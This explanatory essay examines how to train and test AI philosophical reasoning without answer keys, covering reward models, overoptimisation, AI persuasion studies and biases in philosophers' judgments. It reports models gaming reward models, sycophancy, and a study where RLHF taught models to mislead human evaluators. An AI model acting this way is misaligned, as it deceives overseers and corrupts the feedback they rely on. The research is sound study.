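# Training and evaluating AI philosophical reasoning without ground-truth answers

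## What does it mean to train or test philosophy without an answer key?

Developers improve a language model by scoring its responses and adjusting it to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call this score the reward signal. The method works best when the score is based on ground truth, an accepted correct answer to compare the response with. Competition mathematics and much of programming have ground truth, but philosophy mostly lacks it. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether people have free will and what makes an action right, and they have no agreed answers that a developer could score a model against. Training a model to reason well about such questions, or testing whether it already does, therefore requires another way to score its responses.

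### How a model learns from a score

A language model begins as a program that predicts the next word of a text. Developers usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers, so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing the text, and then train it further using scores for its answers.

One source of scores is human preference. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes the basic recipe. Starting from a model that can follow instructions, developers collect people's choices between alternative answers and fit a separate reward model to those choices. They then train the language model to write answers to which the reward model gives a high number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual formula for the fitting step. If r(A) and r(B) are the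 scores of two answers, the chance that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

A reward model fitted to people's choices between essays on free will gives each essay a score. Under the usual logistic formula, two essays with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an essay that leads by two points has about an 88% chance of being preferred. Adding a hundred to every score changes none of these probabilities, so the comparisons determine only the differences between scores. The model could rank one essay above another, but no particular score would mean that an essay is sound.

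Liu and his co-authors take an example from PRISM, a collection of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. When asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the participant preferred that answer. It was more accurate, but it was also longer and more careful in tone, and the recorded choice does not show which of these qualities led the participant to prefer it. This is why Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality one cares about. Developers commonly add a penalty that grows as the model being trained drifts from its starting point, because the reward model may be badly wrong about text unlike its own training data.

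A verifier is a procedure, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, that reliably decides whether an answer is correct, so there is no need to model anyone's taste. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) is a well-known demonstration of training with verifiers. The model attempted each question 16 times. For mathematics problems, it had to put its final answer in a fixed place, typically a box, where a simple rule could compare it with the reference answer. For programming problems, a compiler could run the code against prepared test cases. The training algorithm then scored each attempt relative to its group by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. Each right attempt then gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the model shifts towards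 whatever it did in the right ones. If all 16 fail, they all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing about correctness from that question.

Nobody had to write out or grade the reasoning. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of this training because it had observed that models come to exploit them in large runs. It used them later for general requests with no answer to match.

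*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists verifiers for mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions with answers in a database, and games with a winner. A verifier can fail, since a wrong program may pass weak tests, but a programmer can then write better tests.

The same method gives a model a reward of 1 if its answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not, but an ethical question such as whether it is permissible to use pigs in medical experiments has no agreed reference answer. If somebody enters "no", the software will run, and training will reward agreement with that person, whether or not that person is right. Entering the majority view of moral philosophers would likewise reward agreement with moral philosophers. Metaphysical questions, such as whether the future already exists, also lack a reference answer. A program could check whether a quotation from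 Kant is accurate or whether a conclusion follows formally from its premises, but these checks would rarely settle a dispute about free will, because the philosophers who disagree have usually quoted accurately and reasoned validly.

Collecting checkable questions from many more subjects does not seem to fill the gap, at least for open-ended conversation. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model, each on 5,000 prompts, with the same algorithm, varying only the prompts and the source of the reward.

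| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Mathematics (MATH500) | Open-ended conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics prompts, verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

An earlier model, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions from a range of subjects, scored only 30.3 on the conversation test. The judge on that test was another language model choosing the answer it preferred, so a high score may show that preference training teaches a model to produce answers favored by a judge with similar preferences. More surprisingly, the model trained on chat prompts did almost as well in mathematics as the one trained with the verifier, even though it was trained without reference answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned something about correctness. The same may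 be true in philosophy, but it can't be tested there by marking answers, as it can in mathematics.

### Conceptual questions

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call the questions at issue conceptual, and define them roughly by two properties:

- People have no realistically accessible ground truth for the question, and no widely accepted method for resolving it.
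- People can make progress on it by considering and debating arguments.

Free will meets both conditions. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers, does not, because mathematicians agree on what would settle it even though nobody knows whether it is true. A question can therefore be extremely hard and still fall outside the definition. The design of voting systems raises both kinds of question. Which properties a good voting rule should have is a conceptual question, but whether a given list of properties is inconsistent is a matter for proof.

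A single specialty can include both questions with right answers and questions without them. DTBench, a test of decision theory (the study of rational choice), has 407 multiple-choice questions with right answers. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly. Another 130 questions ask about a model's attitudes, for example towards Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, you can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box containing a thousand dollars. A highly reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes the results, leaves the attitude questions out of the score because they have no objectively correct answers. A model's score therefore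 doesn't reflect its view on Newcomb's problem, which divides decision theorists.

Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, compares philosophy with futurism and with arguments that a new AI system is safe to deploy, which are also hard to check. Nobody can grade a ten-year forecast today, but we can grade the same forecaster's older or shorter-range predictions and learn something from the results. Ethics never seems to provide this kind of feedback. We can observe which moral views gain agreement over time, but agreement doesn't settle whether they are right.

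### Tests, arguments and dispositions

A signal that is good enough for testing a model may be useless for training one. Liu and colleagues explain this by treating the reward model's score as an imperfect estimate of an answer's true quality. In a test, the model has not adapted to the score, so if the errors are modest, the ranking will be roughly right. Training pushes the model towards whatever answers score highest, including many that the reward model overrates. It also pushes the model towards kinds of text that were rare or absent when people gave their preferences. So a reward model can predict new human choices well and still be a poor training target. For example, a grader that slightly overrates confident prose might rank existing essays sensibly, but a model trained against it could learn to write confident prose with little substance, which researchers call overoptimisation.

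It also matters whether the grader scores an argument or its conclusion. Cooper and colleagues concede that they cannot say whether utilitarianism, the theory that one should bring about the greatest total well-being, is the best moral theory, but they think they can often say whether an objection to it is good. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism and Bob objects that it fails when the amounts of well-being are infinite. His objection is sensible if Alice left open whether her claim covers such cases, but nearly irrelevant if she restricted it to finite ones, and people who accept utilitarianism can agree on that with people who reject it. If this is right, arguments are easier to grade than conclusions, although a high score for an argument doesn't show that its conclusion is true. The group has built a dataset of expert-rated arguments on this premise.

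Carlsmith distinguishes the capability to do well the sort of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection from the disposition to actually do it. A benchmark in which a model rates an argument measures capability, under a prompt that already makes clear that careful reasoning is wanted. It gives little information about how the same model would reason halfway through a negotiation, when a question about honesty comes up without being identified as one and perhaps no person will read the exchange. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to acquire the capability by default and regards disposition as the main challenge. He adds that when systems acquire the capability may still matter, since people would like help from earlier and weaker systems too.

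### Why people want the signal

Part of the motivation is the hope that AI systems will give useful advice. Cooper and colleagues argue that these systems could help people understand and reduce the risks of AI itself, but that much of this work offers no practical empirical feedback and depends on the kind of argument found in philosophy. Current training relies on abundant data and reliable feedback, so models tend to be weaker at this work. If so, it matters how early they become good at it relative to when more dangerous abilities arrive. On the group's index, which combines judgments of arguments, logical consistency and decision theory, the best model in August 2026 scored 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024.

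Rising scores would not entirely reassure Wei Dai, who has written about AI and philosophy for many years. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* he compares the problem to the malformed hands in early AI-generated pictures. Anyone can see that a hand has six fingers, so developers could always tell how far they had to go. Bad philosophy is much harder to recognise. In the comments, he worries about models that only seem to get better at philosophy, because people might start to trust them and be hard to dissuade.

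The other part of the motivation is that AI systems will have to apply familiar concepts in unfamiliar situations. Developers want these systems to be honest and not to manipulate people, but both concepts developed among humans with roughly comparable powers. Carlsmith imagines a system that can predict how a person will respond to anything it might write. The system wants to ask whether some way of dealing with people counts as manipulation, but it can foresee that one wording of the question will get a yes and another a no, so choosing a wording raises the same question about manipulation. Such a system has to work out for itself how to extend the concept, and it should do so in a way that people would endorse.

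Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks others have taken this line of thought too far. In his view, nobody needs to solve consciousness or metaethics before building advanced AI, or even know what a solution would look like. It doesn't take subtle philosophy to recognize that the worst things a rogue system might do, such as killing everyone or lying about its motives, are bad. A well-behaved system that is unsure can often ask. Many borderline cases matter less because they are borderline, and people often get philosophical questions wrong without disaster. He makes an exception for manipulation, which he considers urgent because most advanced systems will be in a position to manipulate their users, including the researchers who study them. This seems a reasonable way to narrow the problem, but a great deal may depend on the remaining questions, and their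 answers are no easier to score.

The role of the training or test signal depends on whether philosophical questions have true answers. Realists think that at least some do, independently of what anyone feels or endorses. For them, the signal is evidence about a hidden fact, and the main danger is an error that all the graders share. Anti-realists deny that there is such a fact, most commonly in ethics. One commenter on Wei Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* suspects that there may be no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences. Another replies that this would make the work more pressing, since people would have to settle which ways of reasoning they endorse before handing the reasoning over to something smarter. Carlsmith leaves the question open but takes the anti-realist possibility seriously. If it is correct, a brilliant system could reason without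 any mistake and still reach conclusions people would reject, and teaching it philosophy would be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching them physics. Anti-realists therefore need the signal to guide the system, and they also have to decide whose reflection the signal should follow.

Several methods could stand in for an answer key. Experts can grade whole answers or rate single arguments. Software can try to measure argument quality directly, and a language model can apply a written list of criteria. Developers might reward a model for holding coherent beliefs, finding counterexamples, or winning a debate against another AI. They might use the judgments people reach after long deliberation, or reward correct forecasts of what philosophers will later agree on. Or they might train on subjects that do have answers, or with graders weaker than the model, and hope that the skill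 carries over.

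## How can a score reward persuasion instead of insight?

A text can earn a high score from any of these methods without deserving it. Suppose philosophers are grading essays on free will. One essay might get a high grade because it exposes a premise that its opponents had overlooked, and another might get the same grade because it agrees with the grader. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model learns to tell people what they already believe. A utilitarian and a Kantian could each train a sycophantic model, and the two models would earn equally high scores from their trainers for defending opposite conclusions.

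### Choosing the best of a hundred answers

Let an answer's score be S = Q + E. Q is the answer's insight, meaning its merit apart from its power to persuade the judge. E is its persuasiveness, here meaning whatever sways the judge without adding merit. Suppose Q and E are unrelated, each follows a bell curve centered on zero, and Q has a variance of 1. A model writes 100 answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. *Artificial Influence* (2023) compares this to having a team of speechwriters and choosing the speech most likely to sway the audience.

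The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Q and E contribute to that lead in proportion to their variances, so

gain in Q = 2.5 × Var(Q) / √(Var(Q) + Var(E))

and the gain in E has Var(E) on top instead. If E also has a variance of 1, the winner leads the average answer by about 3.5 points, half of them insight and half persuasiveness. If E has a variance of 3, because answers differ more in polish than in merit, the winner leads by 5 points, but only 1.25 of them are insight. The last two rows of the table drop the assumption that Q and E are unrelated.

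| Variance of E | Correlation of Q and E | Gain in insight | Gain in persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.25 | 3.8 |
| 3 | −0.7 | −0.4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

As long as Q and E are unrelated bell curves, selecting from more answers always brings more insight. In the second case, the highest-scoring of 10,000 answers would gain about 1.9 points of insight and 5.8 points of persuasiveness. A negative correlation between Q and E can reverse this, and one may arise because careful philosophy often involves conceding points and admitting doubt, which a judge may find unimpressive. With a correlation of −0.7, the winning answer has less insight on average than an answer picked at random. The reversal starts when the correlation falls below −1 divided by the standard deviation of E, a threshold of about −0.58 here.

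Rare but very effective tricks can also reduce the gain in insight. Suppose, in the earlier case where E has a variance of 1, that one answer in a hundred also contains a trick that adds ten points to the judge's score and nothing to the answer's merit. A batch of 100 includes at least one such answer about 63% of the time, and that answer nearly always wins. If it is the only one in the batch, its expected insight is just average. The average gain in insight across batches therefore falls from 1.8 to about 0.8. A quantity has a heavy tail when extreme values are much more common than a bell curve implies. If E has a sufficiently heavy tail and Q doesn't, a developer who searches through more and more answers finds ever stronger tricks, and the gain in insight shrinks towards zero. If instead brilliant arguments are the rare extremes and all the tricks are modest, a long search mostly finds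 brilliant arguments, provided the judge can recognise them.

### What happened when researchers trained on a proxy

Gao and colleagues studied this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring human preferences precisely throughout training would have required very many labels, so they used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of humans. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, then raised the proxy score by either picking the best of many answers or using reinforcement learning. The gold score rose at first and then fell.

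For reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score fits a simple formula:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and α and β depend on factors such as the size of the proxy model. The curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero when d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak. A developer who trained that far would lose all the improvement measured by the gold model, and the proxy score would not show the loss.

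This is worse than the calculation with unrelated bell curves, in which insight never falls. The likely reason is that the proxy is less reliable on unfamiliar text. The experiment shows what happens when a developer trains on an imitation of a grader, but it can't show how far the grader was from the truth, because the gold model is also only a model.

Later work suggests that this problem is hard to fix. Rafailov and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), studied methods that train directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. Using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality, they found that quality rose and then fell in the same way. The formula above fitted their results well, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the shape is better established than the equation. They also tried correcting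 for length, since judges often favour longer answers, but this didn't reduce the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. A model trained with such a correction can still exploit other features that judges find persuasive.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a follow-up from September 2026, notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but didn't find a clear law for its effect. A developer therefore can't use their curves to work out whether going from 500 to 5,000 essays graded by philosophers would be enough to postpone the decline.

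In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues compared two rewards for training a model to answer questions and write programs. The questions had known answers, and humans judged the model's work. One reward was the ordinary, imperfect kind. The other, an oracle, rewarded an answer only if it was correct and a program only if it passed every test. They concluded that the model learned from the ordinary reward to exploit human weaknesses and to persuade evaluators even when it was wrong. With the oracle, correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the oracle did not reward the model for explaining itself well, and evaluators often marked its answers as "unsure".

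So approval and correctness diverged in both directions. The researchers could see this only because they had the correct answers. Someone who ran the same training on essays about personal identity would see approval rise but have no correct answers to check it against.

### How far AI can move people

The danger grows with the model's ability to persuade, and current systems are very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. Chats in the first study typically took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to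 politics.

| Human persuaders | Shift in attitude, in points above control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers tried to make the human debaters as strong as possible. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. They improved by an average of one point, which was too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI still led by about four points.

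The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and it then did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Without the limits, it replied in under a second with about 294 words, whereas debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

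*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier large experiments with similar results, in which the amount of factual detail in a message mattered more than tailoring it to the listener. Evidence on tailoring is mixed.

For training on philosophy, the participants' opinions of the arguments may matter more than their opinions of the policies. They rated the strength of the AI's arguments about 12 points lower when it had to write briefly. Some of that drop may be fair, because a case with fewer reasons can be weaker. But a reward based on ratings of argument strength would also favor longer answers, so a model could learn to raise its score by writing more.

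These experiments weren't about philosophy, and the participants were members of the public. Expert graders may also be susceptible, since knowing more about the issue didn't seem to give participants much protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among those who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more. The AI didn't need special training to persuade them, as the researchers prompted it to supply information. Training that raises a persuasion-sensitive score could make an AI considerably more persuasive.

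The AI could also change what people did. When participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI raised giving by 21 pence above the control group, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. But when the researchers contacted some participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. A developer could ask philosophers to grade an essay again after several months, in the hope that its superficial appeal would have faded. However, the experiment doesn't show whether good arguments have longer-lasting effects than bad ones.

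### Should plausibility be the target?

A March 2024 discussion on the forum LessWrong raises the broader question of whether anyone should train AI on the plausibility of its philosophy at all. Readers of a review of *The Cognitive-Theoretic Model of the Universe*, a metaphysical system by Chris Langan, disagreed about whether the system was deep or empty. One commenter imagined having to evaluate a superintelligent AI's elaborate philosophical systems in a few years. Another replied, perhaps as a joke, that luckily we can train AIs to give answers that sound plausible.

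A commenter objected that this would make it even harder to find out whether the AI was any good at philosophy, and later gave a fuller argument:

- People who start out confused about philosophy can come to find any of several incompatible philosophies very plausible.
- Which one they end up with depends on the path they took. The commenter's example is the divergence between analytic, continental and non-Western philosophy.
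- Training directly for plausibility therefore gives little assurance of arriving at the truth.

The commenter would rather train the AI in some other way, have an independent reason to expect it to be competent, and use plausibility only to catch errors.

A critic in the thread asked how anyone could train an AI to do philosophy without relying on what people find plausible. The critic argued that an AI that imitates human philosophers partly inherits their sense of what is plausible, and that consistency checks reward "a particular notion of plausibility". An environment in which good philosophy is useful for some other goal might produce a capable AI, but the critic had no idea what such an environment would look like. The critic concluded that people always rely on something like how good an answer seems to them, even when judging their own thoughts, but that they might avoid a large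 gap in ability between whoever produces the answer and whoever judges it.

The critic is probably right that judgment comes in somewhere, but throwing out implausible answers still differs from choosing the most plausible one. In the earlier example with the ten-point trick, suppose the developer only discards the lower-scoring half of the answers and picks one of the rest at random. The chosen answer contains the trick about 2% of the time, compared with 63% for the top-scoring answer, though the average gain in insight is about 0.6 instead of 0.8. If the answers came from a model trained to please the same judge, the trick would no longer be rare, and answers containing it would pass even this lenient filter. It therefore matters that the training does not use the judge's impressions.

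A reader can catch errors even in a system that nobody can judge as a whole. In *Comment on ‘The Cognitive-Theoretic Model of the Universe’* (2024), a reader with a doctorate in programming languages checked one passage in which Langan presents a "generative grammar". A grammar needs rules for deriving things from it, and the reader found none. A defender answered that the passage only makes sense to someone who has understood the rest of the framework. The builder of any large system can give that reply, so a failed check may lower confidence in the system without ending the dispute.

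The proposal doesn't say where the independent reason to trust the AI would come from. Wei Dai has long been interested in one possible source, a solution to metaphilosophy, the question of what philosophical reasoning is and how it works. *The argument from philosophical difficulty* (Dai, 2019) considers a future in which people solve metaphilosophy and then program the solution into an AI. Dai doesn't regard any of the futures he compares as an easy solution. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he suggests that defending people against AI persuasion may also require solving metaphilosophy. If so, developers can't simply rely on human judgment until metaphilosophy is solved, because they would need the solution to protect that judgment.

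### Does merit persuade?

One objection is that persuasiveness and merit are correlated. Clear writing helps a reader follow an argument and also exposes its weak points. Bad arguments attract rebuttals, and many people lose confidence in them. If Q and E have a correlation of +0.5, the best of 100 answers gains about 2 points of insight instead of 1.25, even when E varies more than Q (see the table above).

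This is a good reason not to dismiss human judgment. But even when score and merit correlate fairly well, a search for the highest score can select mostly for persuasiveness. If Q and E are unrelated and E has a variance of 3, the score still has a correlation of 0.5 with insight, but three-quarters of the winner's lead is persuasiveness. The correlation may also weaken once a model trains on the score, because the model can try a million variations on the same grader, which most human authors haven't had the chance to do.

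A more promising version of the reply comes from a discussion published by Forethought, a research organisation. One participant argues that people can judge an AI by whether the basic philosophical norms it follows are independently plausible, as well as by whether its past answers were right. A norm such as "look for the best version of the opposing view" applies to thousands of questions, so it's harder to fake than a single conclusion. This test still depends on what people find plausible, and a model could learn to state good norms without following them, so the judges would have to examine its actual reasoning.

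### Ways to validate a score

Researchers can check a score before and during training, for instance by planting flaws in the work it grades. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) collects solutions to difficult problems in which experts have confirmed that there is an error and what it is, so researchers can see whether a grader finds the actual error or relies on a shortcut that may fail on harder problems. In philosophy, an experimenter could take a sound objection to utilitarianism and change the meaning of "well-being" halfway through, leaving the prose as polished as before, and a useful score should drop. If the experimenter instead polishes the style and leaves the argument alone, the score should hardly move. But experimenters can only plant flaws they know about, and a model under training pressure may find new ones.

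Trials on questions with hidden answers can reveal failures that nobody planted. Graders score arguments about mathematics or programming without seeing the solutions. The developer trains a model on their scores and only then compares the model's answers with the key. Wen and colleagues found an unplanted failure in an experiment of this kind. However, a score that works in mathematics may not work in ethics, where the graders may have different weaknesses.

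Hiding an essay's source from graders takes little effort and removes one kind of persuasiveness. One commenter in the Langan thread admitted that the author's reputation for a very high IQ had attracted some attention to the theory. A grader who doesn't know whether an essay came from a famous philosopher, a student or an AI can't reward it for its author's reputation. Graders may still guess the source, especially if the model has a recognisable style, and hiding it doesn't stop confident prose from swaying them.

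The developer can also keep a second signal out of training, such as grades from a different group of philosophers. Gao and colleagues' gold model had this role. Suppose again that E has a variance of 3 and that the best of 100 answers leads on the training score by 5 points. If the second group falls for entirely different tricks, its scores rise by only 1.25 points, which is the true gain in insight. If half the variance in E comes from weaknesses that both groups share, the second group's scores rise by about 3.1 points, and the developer greatly overestimates the improvement. Philosophers trained in the same tradition probably share many weaknesses. If the developer keeps picking the version of the model that the second group rates highest, that group's grades also gradually become a training signal.

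### Three tests for a signal

The following chapters cover each candidate signal, including philosophers' grades, audience reactions of the kind Hackenburg and colleagues studied, rubrics applied by model judges, and debates between AIs. Three questions apply to every signal.

1. Does it track merit? On ordinary answers, better arguments should tend to get higher scores. Planted flaws and hidden answers give the most direct evidence, because agreement among graders may only mean that they have the same tastes.
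2. Can someone raise it without adding merit? Length may go with quality in student essays, but once students know that length earns marks, anyone can pad an essay. To find out, researchers have to try hard to raise the score, ideally by training a model on it, and then look at what they got.
3. Does it work above the grader's own level? A reader can often recognise a good counterexample that they would never have thought of, but may be lost in a long and original theory. Researchers could have undergraduates grade professional papers whose flaws specialists have already identified. They have no such key for work that exceeds the specialists, and *FindTheFlaws* reports that models already outperform human experts on some of its material, notably a set of medical questions.

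## How reliable are professional philosophers as graders?

The most obvious substitute for an answer key is to pay philosophers to grade a model's essays and train the model on their grades. Philosophers already grade essays as part of their job, and they are more likely than other readers to notice that an objection is fifty years old or that a premise has changed meaning halfway through an argument. But the model would also learn any mistakes they make consistently.

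Suppose a philosopher is grading an essay on whether it is ever permissible to kill one person to save five. She has intuitions about the cases in the essay, such as that it would be wrong to push someone in front of a train. She also has a view on the theory the essay defends. And she has to assess the argument, by checking whether the premises support the conclusion and whether the author has answered the obvious objections. She could be good at judging cases, theories or arguments and bad at judging the others. Judging arguments is probably the most important for grading, but most of the experiments are about intuitions.

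### Intuitions about cases

Philosophers often test a theory against imagined cases, and count it against the theory if nearly everyone finds its implications wrong. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) recounts how experimental philosophers have reported since the early 2000s that intuitions also vary with things that seem irrelevant, such as the order in which people read the cases. The most popular response, the expertise defence, is that the early experiments tested laypeople almost exclusively, and trained philosophers may be less easily swayed, just as mathematicians are better than laypeople at mathematics. Timothy Williamson, a prominent defender of this view, puts the burden of proof on the critics. People accept that training improves philosophers' informal reasoning and close reading of texts, and he sees no special reason to doubt that it also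 improves their handling of thought experiments.

Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010), in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, answered that the defence relies on the empirical claim that philosophical training gives enough protection against these particular mistakes. They considered several forms philosophers' expertise might take, including practice at entertaining hypothetical situations, and found no good reason to expect any of them to provide that protection. Philosophers may lack it because they usually never find out that an intuition about a runaway train, for example, was mistaken, whereas a chess player who misjudges a position tends to lose the game. The lack of an answer key is therefore a problem for training the graders as well as the model.

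*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) tested whether the order of scenarios affects the moral judgments of professional philosophers, academics from other fields and non-academics. One pair of scenarios came from the trolley problem. In Switch, you can divert a runaway boxcar from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, you can stop it only by pushing a heavy man into its path. Among philosophers who read Switch first, 54% rated the two actions as equally good or bad, compared with 73% of those who read Push first. Among non-academics, the figures were 53% and 68%. Most people condemn pushing the man whichever scenario they read first, but those who have just condemned it often condemn flipping the switch too. The judgments of philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics were no more stable than anyone else's.

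A second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), tested philosophers under conditions meant to favor expertise. It recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half were told to consider arguments against their first reaction and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long over the trolley cases as the other half, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. On a seven-point scale of moral badness, participants gave Switch an average of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. The study found no reliable difference between philosophers and the others in the size of this effect, although the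 sample was large enough that even a small difference would probably have been detected.

They also tested framing, the effect of describing the same options in different words. In one scenario, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme would certainly save 200 of them, while the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, but only 32% did when they were described in terms of lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

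Philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues did no better, nor did those who said their opinions had been stable beforehand. Among ethics specialists, 26% rated the two trolley cases alike when Switch came first, compared with 56% when it came second. Among other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The difference between the two groups' shifts was not statistically significant, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared many subgroups, so it is not good evidence that studying ethics makes people less stable.

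One objection is that the philosophers may have been responding sensibly to the wording. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be saved, which would make the safe programme better than one that saves exactly 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have influenced responses to the second scenario people read just as much, but it influenced them less. They also think experts would have known that the numbers were meant to be exact. They admit that the responses might be rational on some other interpretation.

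Horvath and Wiegmann's own preregistered experiment covered five kinds of framing. In one scenario, Carl can make a noise that will divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Some participants read that the five would be saved, and others that the fisherman would be killed. Across all five scenarios, framing affected both moral philosophers and laypeople. The effect looked smaller among the philosophers, but the difference was not significant. The shark scenario was more encouraging, since the wording had a significant effect only on laypeople. When Schwitzgebel asked about this in the comments, Wiegmann said that the result would not survive a correction for testing several effects, though he would bet on it replicating.

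Some reports of bias among philosophers may be wrong. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) found that philosophers' moral judgments depended on whether a scenario cast them as the person acting or as an observer. Horvath and Wiegmann couldn't reproduce this and suspect that the effect doesn't exist in philosophers or laypeople. There is stronger evidence that the order of scenarios and the wording of gambles influence philosophers' judgments.

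Outside ethics, specialists seem to have some advantages. In one experiment about knowledge, a girl guesses the result of a coin flip. About a third of laypeople agreed that she knew the result, compared with 4% of specialists in the theory of knowledge. The standard view in the field is also that someone who looks at the one real barn in an area full of convincing fakes doesn't know that it is a barn. When asked about similar cases, though, the specialists tended to say that the person does know. A developer who took the answers from a textbook would therefore mark many specialists wrong.

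*Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (Schulz, Cokely and Feltz, 2011) reports that experts' judgments about free will varied with their personalities. An essay on free will might therefore get a different grade from graders with different personalities.

A model trained on philosophers' approval could exploit these effects even if it had no concept of deception. The share of philosophers who chose the gamble changed by 47 percentage points with the wording, so an essay in favour of a risky health policy might earn a higher grade if it counted deaths rather than lives saved. An essay against diverting the boxcar might do better if it opened with the man being pushed. Familiarity with the effects didn't protect philosophers in the experiments, so it might not protect graders either. But the participants were judging cases rather than grading essays,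 and graders told to look for slanted wording might notice more of it.

### Verdicts on theories

The order in which philosophers read scenarios can affect the principles they endorse as well as their intuitions. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that he and Cushman asked about the doctrine of double effect at the end of their first experiment. According to this doctrine, it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than to harm them as a foreseen side effect. It is a standard explanation of why you may flip the switch but not push the man. Of the philosophers who had read Switch first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. When the researchers also varied the order of a second pair of scenarios, endorsement ranged from 70% to 28%.

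Schwitzgebel suspects that many of the philosophers judged the cases first, influenced by the order they saw them in, and then chose a principle to fit. A commenter objected that some philosophers think ethical theory should fit principles to judgments about cases. Schwitzgebel answered that a principle chosen this way might well be true, but that the choice had depended on something the philosophers wouldn't accept as a reason. This seems right, and it matters for grading because a grader whose principles change with the last case she read can't use them to correct her intuitions.

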